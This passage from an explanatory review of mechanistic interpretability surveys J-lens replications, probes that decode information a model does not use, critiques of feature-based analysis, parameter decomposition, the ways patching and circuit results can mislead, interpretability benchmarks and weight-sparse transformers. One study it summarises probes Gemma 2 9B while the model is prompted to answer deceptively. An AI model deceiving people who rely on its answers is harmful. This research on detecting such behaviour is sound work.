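Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so outside researchers have to test these claims on other models. Nanda and two collaborators built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 prompts. They reproduced the results on translation and on recognising misspelled words, and found weaker versions of several others. Their tests of poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks could be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen being less capable.

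Their test of two-step questions matters most for claims about reasoning. Swapping the middle concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better, so the depth control that helped rule out the additive explanation in Claude did not rule it out in Qwen. Nanda suspects that the questions relied too much on closely related pairs such as France and Paris. He is still persuaded that models have a "cognitive space" for intermediate results, and regards the J-space as an approximation of it. According to the review, errors in the J-lens vectors probably matter more for swaps and ablations than for reading.

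The Qwen study also found Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" in the J-lens output for puns, crossword clues and lines of verse. When the researchers pushed activations away from these tokens, Qwen became less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. Nanda calls this preliminary, but it suggests that the J-space can hold what a model is about to work out as well as the results.

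Results in small models are mixed. *J-Space* applied the J-lens and the logit lens to "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" in Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The J-lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while "spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26. This reproduces the reading but not the swap. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* offers ready-made lenses for 36 open models and warns that swaps in smaller models can easily be too strong unless the user selects fewer layers.

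*J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested, even with 150 text sequences instead of 30. One of its measures, the rank of the correct answer, is a poor test because the J-lens was also the worst of the three lenses at predicting Claude's next token. But the post reports that the J-lens also did worse on a task that should have favoured it. Nobody has established how large or capable a model must be to develop anything like a J-space.

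### Better averages and the J++ lens

Some of the J-lens's errors arise because it weights all positions equally when it averages. Yan and colleagues measured how strongly a change at each position affected the final layer at later positions, and found that a small share of position pairs accounted for most of the effect, so including the rest adds noise. When they kept only the 10–20% of positions with the strongest effects, the lens became significantly better at finding the right intermediate concepts.

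Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) announced the J++ lens, which addresses the same problem, in *Circuits Updates* in October. It groups each layer's activations into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also filters out spurious tokens and uses a change from another variant, the R-lens. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the R-lens gives cleaner readings in early layers by changing how gradients pass back through the model's nonlinear parts, without changing the activations.

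In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's preliminary tests, the J++ lens found intermediate results more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. It still uses one linear map per layer and reads the result out as tokens, so concepts with no single-token name remain a problem.

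## When information is present in a model but not used

Earlier sections described information that could be read from a model but that the model may not have used, such as answers that appeared before the bridge entity and the language of a passage in some J-space tests. In those cases, nobody knew exactly which intermediate results the model should have needed. A task with a known formula allows a cleaner comparison.

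### Finding a digit in another base

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. The prompt gives a number *N*, a base *B* and a digit position *D*, counted from 0 at the right. In base 7, for example, 500 is 1313, so the digit at position 2 is 3. The formula is

digit = ⌊*N* / *B*ᴰ⌋ mod *B*

Here *B*ᴰ is 7² = 49, and 500/49 is about 10.2, which rounds down to 10. Dividing 10 by 7 leaves a remainder of 3.

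The models had ten layers and handled numbers up to 999 in bases 2 to 30. Three models, trained from different random starting weights, averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base not in their training data.

Linear probes suggested that the models followed the formula. At the token for *D*, which comes after *N* and *B* in the prompt, probes predicted *B*ᴰ best at layer 0 (*R*² = 1.00) and the quotient *N*/*B*ᴰ best at layer 2 (*R*² = 0.96). They predicted the final digit best at the output, in layer 9 (*R*² = 0.94). This order matches the order of the steps in the formula.

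Darade and Thorat compared these scores with two baselines. The first predicted the quotient directly from the raw values of *N*, *B* and *D*. Its *R*² was only 0.50, so simple correlations with the input don't explain the probe's success. The second was an untrained network with the same design and random weights. Probes could already read much of the quotient from this network, in some cases nearly as well as after training. At the *D* token, training closed at most 33% of the gap between the untrained network's score and a perfect one. For example, a rise from 0.94 to 0.96 would close a third of the gap. For *B*ᴰ, training closed 98%.

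### What the output takes from the *D* token

If the model produces its answer from the quotient at the *D* token, changing that quotient should change the answer. Darade and Thorat tested this by patching the keys and values that the output positions read from that token, at every layer. Each replacement came from a prompt that differed in only one of the three inputs. The table gives an example of each kind of replacement for the question about 500 in base 7, with average results for the three models.

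| Input that differed | Example of the other prompt | Kept the original answer | Gave the other prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *N* | 300 in base 7, position 2 (answer 6) | 100% | 0% |
| *B* | 500 in base 9, position 2 (answer 6) | 100% | 0% |
| *D* | 500 in base 7, position 3 (answer 1) | 0% | 99.84% |

The quotient depends on all three inputs, but only a change in *D* affected the answer. The output positions therefore use the *D* token to determine which digit is requested, and do not use the quotient that a probe can read there. A second source for the quotient could have masked the effect of the swaps, but conflicting quotients would then probably have made at least a few answers wrong.

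The researchers also blocked the output positions from attending to the *D* token. Blocking this attention in layers 2 to 9 left accuracy at 91%, but blocking it in layer 1 as well reduced accuracy to 35%, close to the 32% when they blocked it in every layer. The output thus depends mostly on the token's early state, before the quotient is most readable. This is weaker evidence than the swaps, because probes could already read the quotient quite well in earlier layers.

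The models might still have combined *N*, *B* and *D* elsewhere in the prompt. To check, Darade and Thorat searched for a small set of attention connections that could do the task alone. The circuits they found kept about 20% of the candidate connections and were 93.40% accurate. In these circuits, information about *N*, *B* and *D* travelled along mostly separate routes and met only at the output positions. Of the 18 routes found across the three models, 17 appeared in all three. These circuits are sufficient for most of the task, but other circuits might be too.

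The study doesn't explain how the output positions combine the three inputs. The model may calculate the quotient again at those positions or use a different method. Darade and Thorat therefore claim only that the model's output doesn't use the quotient at the *D* token as its intermediate result. They don't claim that the model never follows the formula.

### Features that match a probe and features that change the answer

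Even when a model uses the direction a probe has found, the probe's weights may be a poor guide to which features matter. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a probe that detects true statements in Gemma 2 9B. The prompts told the model to be deceptive when judging statements "True" or "False". Removing the probe's whole direction from layer 20 flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the model uses information along that direction.

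The researchers then split the activations into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and again by how much a small change in each would affect the difference between the "True" and "False" logits. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one. The table shows the effect of removing 16 features chosen in different ways.

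| Features removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Closest match to the probe's direction | 6.1% |
| Largest estimated effect on the logits | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

The most effective set took into account how strongly each feature fired. A probe's score is approximately

score ≈ sum over features of (activation of the feature) × (match with the probe's direction)

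so a feature that matches the probe closely but rarely fires contributes little. The probe did help to find causally important features, but only in combination with their activations.

Removing the 16 closest matches also shifted the probe's score about three times as much as removing the features high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. A feature can therefore have a large effect on the probe's score but little effect on the model's answers. This evidence comes from one layer of one model, and the gap was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half. In that test, removing features high in both rankings flipped 12.2% of the answers, compared with 8.5% for features high only in the probe's ranking.

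### Information that matters but is hard to decode

A model that counts objects in images shows the opposite mismatch. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and gives each patch its own residual stream. An additional position, the CLS token, gathers information from the patches and produces the answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) trained such a model to count up to ten objects, then patched activations between pairs of images, such as one with two objects and a copy with one of them removed.

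Researchers gave a model two images, one with a single object and one with the same object plus another. In the middle layers, they replaced the shared object's activation in one image with its activation from the other. Using the activation from the two-object image changed the model's answer for the one-object image from 1 to 2, and the reverse replacement changed 2 to 1. The object was identical in both images, so its activation must have carried information about the rest of the image. Yet linear probes could not read the count accurately from the object's image patches in those layers. Their accuracy passed 90% only in the final layers, where replacing activations at the same positions no longer affected the answer.

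The CLS token showed the opposite pattern. Probes could read the count from it in the middle layers with over 90% accuracy, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still adding information to the CLS token in the middle layers, so later updates may override a patched count.

Each object patch may hold only part of the count. In one test, the researchers removed two of three objects and then patched in the original activation for the remaining one. The answer rose from 1 to 2 but never reached 3. A probe has to find the total in a single patch, but the model can combine information from many. The experiment shows that linear probes can miss information the model uses. Another kind of probe, or one that reads several patches together, might find it.

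### Why decoding and use come apart

Some readable information is a by-product of calculations the model uses elsewhere. A transformer applies the same weights at every token position, so layers that help calculate a digit at the output may perform a similar calculation at the *D* token, where no later component uses the result. Darade and Thorat offer this as one possible reason the quotient is readable there.

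Activations also contain patterns that come from the input. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (Chughtai and Bushnaq, 2025) describes a network with two inputs, *x* and *y*, that happen to lie on a complicated curve in all the training data. The network treats the inputs as unrelated, but a researcher who studies its activations will still find the curve. The untrained networks in the digit study and Hänni and colleagues' earlier proof show that random layers can also make new combinations of the input readable.

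A probe can also do part of the calculation itself. Suppose a model stored log *N* and log *B*ᴰ in separate directions. Since

log(*N*/*B*ᴰ) = log *N* − log *B*ᴰ

a linear probe could read the logarithm of the quotient by subtracting one value from the other, even if the model never did. Control tasks would not expose this, because they detect probes that memorise labels, and this probe would work on new inputs too.

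Information that a model uses can be easy to overlook because it accounts for little of the variation in the activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two properties of its input and got both right on new examples. One property was a simple linear function of the input and the other was highly nonlinear. In the last hidden layer, the simple property explained over 50% of the variation and the complex one only about 5%, although the output layer classified both in the same way. Methods that look for the largest patterns of variation would therefore find the simple property and could miss the complex one. The gap narrowed when the researchers trained the network on the complex property first, so part of it came from the order of learning.

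Lampinen and colleagues also give an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The intermediate values look like noise to anyone without the key, yet they determine the correct result.

### What a list of features leaves out

Even if researchers found every feature a model uses and confirmed each one with an intervention, they would still need to explain how the model gets from one feature to the next. Every activation is the output of one computation and the input to another, so a list of features describes only intermediate results. For example, knowing that a model represents Texas and a request for a capital before it represents Austin doesn't show how its weights turn the first two into the third. Similarly, Nanda and colleagues' study of modular addition didn't explain how ReLU neurons, which don't multiply their inputs,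 produce products of cosines and sines.

In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind gives the example of a feature for Arabic text. The feature might respond only to letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it might also depend on grammar. These would be very different computations, but either could produce an "Arabic" feature.

Smith accepts that models represent many features as directions but doubts that they represent nearly everything this way. A system can have tacit knowledge, meaning that it behaves as if it knew a rule without storing the rule anywhere. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because a search through many possible continuations favoured it. The program records the choice, but the reasons for it may exist only in the search as a whole. On this view, circuits are the basic units, and features are results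 that circuits sometimes produce.

Other features may have a clear role but no obvious meaning. For example, a counter of how many times a procedure has run is easy to understand within the procedure, but it may not correspond to anything in the input or output. Labelling such a feature by the texts that activate it would work badly.

Chughtai and Bushnaq add that features found from activations alone may differ from the units the model uses. Suppose a layer represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder will tend to learn four features, one for each combination, because then only one is active at a time, whereas separate colour and shape features would need two. The activations alone don't determine which description is right, because that depends on how later layers use them.

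Another example is a layer of ten neurons that together approximate *x*². The output weights read only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space, which corresponds to the weighted sum that approximates *x*². Splitting the activations into features without considering those weights would probably give several other directions. These might look meaningful because they all vary with *x*, but the model would not use them individually.

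In the discussion below the post, defenders of features replied that researchers can check what later layers do with each one. If red squares and red circles have the same effect, the model is responding to red, and the original labels still helped people understand it. Interventions can also reveal that a feature describes only the data. The authors replied that these checks use information about later computation, which they say researchers need from the start. They also pointed out that individual neurons describe the activations perfectly, so the same defence would apply to neurons.

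How much this objection matters depends on what the features are used for. The swap from Texas to California, for example, would still count as evidence even if Claude 3.5 Haiku divided the information about states differently. Smith also thinks features can be enough for finding examples of something in a model. But concluding that a model contains nothing dangerous because none of its listed features is dangerous requires the much stronger assumption that the list includes everything important. Transcoders partly answer the objection by modelling what a layer does to its input, but they still replace the layer with a different network.

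### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition looks for mechanisms in the weights themselves. It splits each weight matrix into simple pieces that add up to the original:

*W* = *U₁V₁*ᵀ + *U₂V₂*ᵀ + *U₃V₃*ᵀ + … + *Δ*

Each piece reads one direction, *V*, and writes another, *U*, so it contributes (*V* · *h*)*U* when it receives an activation *h*. The remainder *Δ* makes the sum exact. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows superposition.

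A matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, so the method needs a criterion for choosing one. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) required that the pieces add up to the original weights, that they be as simple as possible, and that only a few be needed for any given input. Each piece was a full set of weights for the whole network, and they tested the method only on toy models. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the method's successor made it more practical by using simple pieces like those above and training a function to predict which ones matter.

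Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended this approach to a complete small language model. An auxiliary network gives every piece an importance *g* between 0 and 1 at each token. The weights used for testing are

*W*′ = *m₁U₁V₁*ᵀ + *m₂U₂V₂*ᵀ + … + *mΔ*, with *gᵢ* ≤ *mᵢ* ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ *m* ≤ 1

A piece with an importance of 1 must stay fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can be on, off or partly on. Training adjusts the pieces and their importances to change the model's output as little as possible while keeping few pieces important. Some values of *m* are random, and an adversarial search chooses others to change the output as much as possible.

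Testing many combinations rules out some misleading solutions. For example, the method might replace one general mechanism with ten near-copies, each marked as important for a different group of prompts. The search can expose this by turning on several copies at once, which makes the combined signal too strong and changes the output. Tests with only the relevant copy on would miss the problem. The method must also count two pieces that cancel each other as important if removing just one would change the answer.

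### What parameter decomposition has found so far

Bushnaq and colleagues studied a model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 9,972 active pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token. Allowing more pieces did not increase the number the method used. By contrast, the number of active features in transcoders grew almost as fast as the number available, which suggests that transcoders were splitting broad features into narrower ones.

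Many pieces had recognisable roles, and those in attention layers usually spanned several heads. For example, one piece of a query matrix and one piece of a key matrix together directed attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to those tokens. Studying one head at a time would have revealed only parts of this mechanism.

The decomposition is still approximate. When the researchers kept only the pieces with an importance above zero, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, about where it was after 12% of its training compute. The decomposition is also less robust to longer adversarial searches. A 20-step search changed the output by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence, while a 320-step search changed it by 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is necessarily desirable, because a search can combine tiny effects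 from many irrelevant pieces, but they expect that better methods could make decompositions much more robust.

One study used pieces of a language model to examine how the model continues "The princess lost" with "her". Six pieces were enough to predict "her" with a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's 0.586. Some carried information that the princess is female, while others responded to the verb "lost". But when an adversarial search could vary all the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. A larger set of 150 pieces kept it at 0.443. The small set could produce the answer but did not include everything needed to suppress competing predictions.

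Because each piece has a separate output direction, researchers can also edit the model by hand. Bushnaq and colleagues changed one piece that was active at the start of emoticons such as ":)", so that the model would complete them as surprised faces, ":o". LoRA, a common method for training small changes to a model's weights, had fewer side effects than this manual edit when trained on 947 examples. When trained on only ten, it had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more in other text. The researchers describe the task as cherry-picked because the model had a few pieces devoted almost entirely to emoticons.

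Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computation. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduced the amount needed by extracting only the pieces that matter for chosen inputs and leaving the rest of the weights as a remainder. They isolated the 1,638 pieces that the same four-layer model uses for CSS, a language for styling web pages, with about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A model built from these pieces behaved similarly to the original on CSS and much less so on other languages.

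They then applied the method to a 12-layer model that completes the common Python lines "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". In each of two pairs of pieces, they swapped the output directions of the numpy piece and the pandas piece, correcting for strength. The model then completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", while its predictions for most other text hardly changed. This is stronger evidence than reproducing the original answers, because the method had not trained the pieces to work after such a swap.

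But the pieces may not be a unique set of mechanisms. When researchers repeated the full decomposition of the four-layer model from different random starts, the best-matching pieces had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical directions. The targeted decomposition of the numpy and pandas prompts was more consistent. Vigouroux and Sharkey caution that these short memorised phrases are easy cases, and that the method could miss a mechanism if another can do the same job. Their 12-layer model is only about the size of GPT-2 small.

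Dividing the weights into pieces also doesn't fully explain how a model computes. Each piece performs a linear operation, but the model combines the results through nonlinear steps, including those in its MLP neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues trace how strongly one piece influences another, but say they have not yet worked out the function that connects them.

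## Why patching and circuit results can mislead

Most of the evidence that earlier sections presented for intermediate results comes from interventions, in which researchers changed something inside the model and the answer changed as they had predicted. But an intervention can produce the predicted answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. It can also leave the answer unchanged even though the model was relying on the altered component. And even if a proposed circuit or algorithm passes every test, a different one may pass the same tests.

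### Activations the model never produces

Training adjusts a model's later layers to handle the states that earlier layers produce from text. An intervention can create an off-distribution state, which is one that no text would produce, and the later layers' response to it may have little to do with how they normally process text.

As an invented example, suppose a head adds 9 along one direction for French landmarks and 11 for British ones, and a later neuron computes ReLU(value − 8). The neuron outputs 1 for French landmarks and 3 for British ones. Zeroing the head's output lowers the neuron's output to 0, which neither kind of landmark produces. If the model then answers wrongly, the cause may be the loss of a constant signal of about 10 rather than the loss of information about the country.

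Mean ablation would insert 10 and avoid this problem. It can fail for values arranged around a circle, such as the numbers in the arithmetic studies, because the average of evenly spaced points on a circle is its centre, which represents no number. Swapping in an activation from a real prompt avoids both problems at that location, but the rest of the model still holds information about the original prompt, so the combination may never occur naturally.

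In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025), Grant, Han and colleagues found that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range. They call a shift harmless if it doesn't affect later layers and pernicious if it activates pathways that are normally inactive. As a partial remedy, they add a penalty that keeps altered activations close to natural ones.

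The choice of intervention also affects which components look important. Zhang and Nanda found that corrupting a prompt with random noise can give different results from replacing words in it. They prefer replacing words, because noise is more likely to take the model off-distribution. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports that seemingly minor changes in the ablation method can greatly change a circuit's faithfulness score. The 87% score for the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small therefore depends partly on the mean ablation used to isolate it.

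### Components that compensate for a missing one

When researchers disable one component, others may take over some of its work. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues described this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model. When they ablated an attention layer during factual recall, a later attention layer contributed more to the correct answer. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the model's top answer, so if these layers lower it less after an ablation, that can also hide some of the damage.

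Researchers can measure such self-repair by comparing what a component adds directly to a logit with how far the logit falls when they remove it:

share repaired = 1 − (fall in the logit / direct contribution)

If a head adds 3 to the logit of "euro" but disabling it lowers the logit by only 1, the rest of the model has made up two thirds of the loss. If it made up the whole loss, a researcher who looked only at the final answer would miss the head's contribution.

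In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda reported self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a great deal between prompts, and later components sometimes overcorrected. One cause is the final normalisation step, which divides the last layer's stream by its length. Suppose the stream measures 6 along the direction for "euro", with one head contributing 3 of that, and 8 at right angles to it. Its length is 10, so normalisation leaves 0.6 for "euro". Removing the head reduces the 6 to 3 and the length to about 8.5, so "euro" gets 0.35. It would get 0.30 if the model still divided by 10, so normalisation restores about a sixth of the loss without any other component changing its output.

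To account for self-repair, researchers can freeze later components and measure only the direct effect, as some forms of path patching do. This misses any component that works through others. Researchers can also disable a component together with its backups, but they must find the backups first.

If a two-step question has France as its intermediate step and "euro" as its answer, removing the model's representation of France could activate another route to "euro". The model might then still answer "euro" even if it had been using France. Replacing the representation of France with one of Japan is a safer test. A backup route that restores "euro" could hide the effect of the swap, but it could not produce "yen", so that answer would suggest that the model uses the intermediate step.

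### A patch that opens a dormant path

Researchers often patch a single direction instead of a whole activation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find directions where patching changes the output as a proposed algorithm predicts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a search can find a direction that the model doesn't normally use.

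For a patch from prompt A into prompt B along one direction *v* of length 1, the subspace swap described earlier becomes

*h*′ = *h*(B) + [*v* · *h*(A) − *v* · *h*(B)] *v*

This can change the answer only if the two prompts differ along *v* and later layers respond to changes along *v*. But *v* can meet these two conditions through two unrelated parts. Makelov and colleagues call one part disconnected because it differs between the prompts but has no effect on later layers. They call the other dormant because it could change the output but has the same value for both prompts.

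Their small example is a network that copies its input, *x*, to its output through three hidden units.

| Hidden unit | Value for input *x* | Weight in the output | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | *x* | 0 | disconnected |
| H2 | 0 | 2 | dormant |
| H3 | *x* | 1 | carries the signal |

An input of 1 gives hidden values of (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching from the second into the first along *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds (2, 2, 0), which makes the hidden values (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. But H3, the only unit that normally affects the output, is still 1. The patch used the difference in H1 to turn on H2, which is always 0 in a normal run.

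Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the name-completion task. A single direction in an MLP layer appeared to encode the names' positions, although earlier circuit analysis had found that this layer contributed almost nothing. They found another case in factual recall, and showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of the model's weights. An edit could therefore make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome even if the edited layer never stored the tower's location. This would explain why earlier researchers could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

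Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that such patches reveal real facts about how a network represents information. The small network supports their reading if its units are combined differently. With *a* = H1 + H2 and *b* = H1 − H2, the output is

*a* − *b* + H3

In a normal run this is *x* − *x* + *x*. The patch changes only the first term, giving 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. On this description, *a* always carried the input, but *b* cancelled it. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this equivalent view but find it implausible for real models, because their results suggest that every MLP layer between two communicating components would then contain a pair of signals that cancel.

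Wu and colleagues also criticise the test for illusions, which keeps only the part of *v* that affects the output and checks whether patching along that part still works. For H3 alone, *v* is (0, 0, 1) and that part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along it gives 1.8 instead of 5, so H3 would fail the test even though both sides agree that it carries the signal.

This objection depends on scale. Wu and colleagues note that the original code first rescales each part to length 1, and they expect this to make the discrepancy larger. In this network, however, patching along the rescaled part and patching along the misleading direction both give 5, so the rescaled test doesn't distinguish them.

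Wu and colleagues criticize the language-model experiment more strongly. When Makelov and colleagues patched directions in MLP layers, GPT-2 gave the answer the swap should produce in at most 4.2% of cases, although it solves the task 91.6% of the time without patching. Wu and colleagues consider this a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues relied instead on how much the patch reduced the logit difference between the two names, which can fall a lot without changing the answer.

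The small network still shows that a swap can succeed perfectly through a path the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues recommend also testing how earlier components write the direction and later ones read it. They ran these tests on a residual-stream direction that did encode the names' positions, and they argue that patches to the residual stream are less prone to this problem than patches inside MLP layers. Many of the swaps in earlier sections, including the J-space ones, were made in the residual stream.

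### Several circuits for one behaviour

In 2025, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues examined whether the usual tests pick out a single explanation (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?*). They trained small MLPs on Boolean functions, which are simple enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. They searched for explanations in two ways. The first was to find circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour and then interpret them. The second was to start with an algorithm and look for parts of the network that matched it under interventions.

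Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had more than one valid interpretation. Several algorithms also matched the same network, sometimes with one algorithm matching different parts of it.

An invented network for XOR, which should output 1 when exactly one of its inputs *a* and *b* is 1, shows how this can happen. It contains two pairs of neurons, and each pair supplies half of the output:

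first pair: ½ × [ReLU(*a* + *b*) − 2 ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1)]

second pair: ½ × [ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b* − *a*)]

| *a*, *b* | First pair | Second pair | Full network | Either pair alone, the other mean-ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

If an output above 0.5 counts as "yes", either pair alone gets every case right. The two circuits share no neurons, and the first uses the total of the inputs while the second uses their difference. Researchers might also interpret the first pair differently, with one describing it as "OR but not AND" and another as counting the ones and cancelling a count of two.

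The completeness test described earlier would show that each circuit is incomplete, since the full network still works with either pair removed. A circuit containing all four neurons would do better on this test, but researchers would need another standard to choose between descriptions of those neurons, such as whether later parts of a larger network use the count.

Checking every candidate explanation is possible only in tiny networks, so the study doesn't show how many would remain in a language model. A large model's circuit has to work on many more inputs, which rules out some alternatives, but there are far more circuits to consider. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it only has to predict and control behaviour. Uniqueness matters more if the aim is to learn which steps the model takes.

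### Matching any algorithm to any network

Causal abstraction requires a map between an algorithm's variables and a network's activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, almost any network can be matched to any algorithm that gives the same outputs.

The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable and that different inputs produce different activations in every layer. It also assumes that the activations in each layer can lead to every possible output, and that the network has enough room to hold the algorithm's variables. Text inputs are countable, and the other assumptions are plausible for many networks.

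A model could memorise a direct link from each landmark to its currency. Each landmark would still produce a different activation, so a complex map could encode which country each landmark is in and label a French landmark's activation "France". When researchers use the map to set the country to Britain, it can supply an activation that leads to "pound". The model would then appear to use a country variable, even though all the knowledge about countries comes from the map.

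Sutter and colleagues also tested language models with random weights, which can't do the name-completion task. When they used non-linear maps, interventions on these models gave the algorithm's predicted answer 100% of the time. A perfect match can therefore come entirely from training the map.

Linear maps are much more restrictive, so a successful match is more informative. But using one assumes that the model stores each variable in a linear subspace. The subspace can have several dimensions, so it can contain circles and the curve for character counts, but a linear map would miss information stored in a more complicated way. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction needs some assumption about how models encode information, and that there is no principled way yet to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

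Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose choosing the shortest explanation that is accurate enough. They measure an explanation by how many bits it takes to describe the model's behaviour:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs

A researcher sets a limit on the corrections and then minimises the length of the explanation. They also require it to be accurate for each component it describes, since an explanation can match the final output and still get the steps wrong. If the length included the map, a simple rule would be preferred to a lookup table for thousands of landmarks because it is shorter. But the length depends on the language of the explanation and on what its reader already knows, so some choice remains.

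Researchers can also run the same analysis on a network with random weights, as Darade and Thorat did with their probes, and on a deliberately wrong algorithm. If these controls match as well as the trained network and the proposed algorithm do, the result is not evidence for the mechanism. Researchers can also test the map on new landmarks, as with probes.

### Tests with known answers

Researchers can check whether a method finds the right circuit by testing it on a model whose mechanism is already known. Tracr, a tool released in 2023, creates such models by translating a human-written program into transformer weights, but these weights look quite different from those that training produces. InterpBench, from 2024, offers more realistic models, each trained so that chosen components carry out a given algorithm and the remaining components don't affect the output.

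The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues released in 2025, compares methods on four tasks and five models. One part tests how well a method finds the components and connections behind a behaviour. It scores circuits of several sizes on how well they perform and how closely they match the full model. The other part uses swaps to test whether a method can find a particular variable inside an activation.

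The best methods for finding circuits estimated each connection's effect from gradients or learned which connections to keep. DAS was best at finding variables, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than individual neurons. Submissions to a shared task at the BlackboxNLP workshop later in 2025 improved on these results by combining several methods to find circuits and using non-linear maps to find variables.

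The benchmark allows a fair comparison between methods, but a high score doesn't establish that a method has found the mechanism. Only the InterpBench model comes with a known circuit. For the other models, the benchmark measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, and several different circuits could score equally well. DAS is also the method at the centre of the dispute over dormant paths, and Sutter and colleagues' result shows how non-linear maps can raise accuracy by performing part of the computation themselves.

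Testing a circuit on new kinds of prompt can expose errors in its description that don't show up on the original data. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the name-completion circuit on altered prompts. The circuit still worked on some prompts where the algorithm researchers had attributed to it should have failed. Its components were useful beyond the original data, but the description of what they did was incomplete.

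### Training models to have simpler circuits

Another approach is to train a model whose circuits are easier to find. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after each training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

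One study compared circuits in sparse and ordinary models on simple Python tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, the researchers used mean ablation to remove as many parts of the model as possible while keeping performance at a set level. At the same training loss, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in the ordinary ones.

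The quotation-mark circuit uses two neurons in an early MLP layer and one attention head. One neuron detects any quotation mark, and the other distinguishes single from double. At the end of the string, the head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output, which determines the closing mark. The circuit can do the task without the rest of the model, and removing its few connections makes the model fail at the task.

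Another circuit tracks nested brackets by averaging a signal over the preceding text. The researchers predicted from this that extra text would dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and it did. This confirmed prediction is better evidence for the mechanism than the circuit's ability to reproduce the answers used to find it.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. Larger sparse models balanced ability and interpretability better, but the researchers struggled to keep circuits simple beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A simple circuit in a sparse model also doesn't show that an ordinary model works the same way. In preliminary experiments, the researchers trained connections between a sparse model and an existing dense one so that changes to readable parts of the sparse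 model would have corresponding effects in the dense one.

### Google DeepMind turns to practical goals

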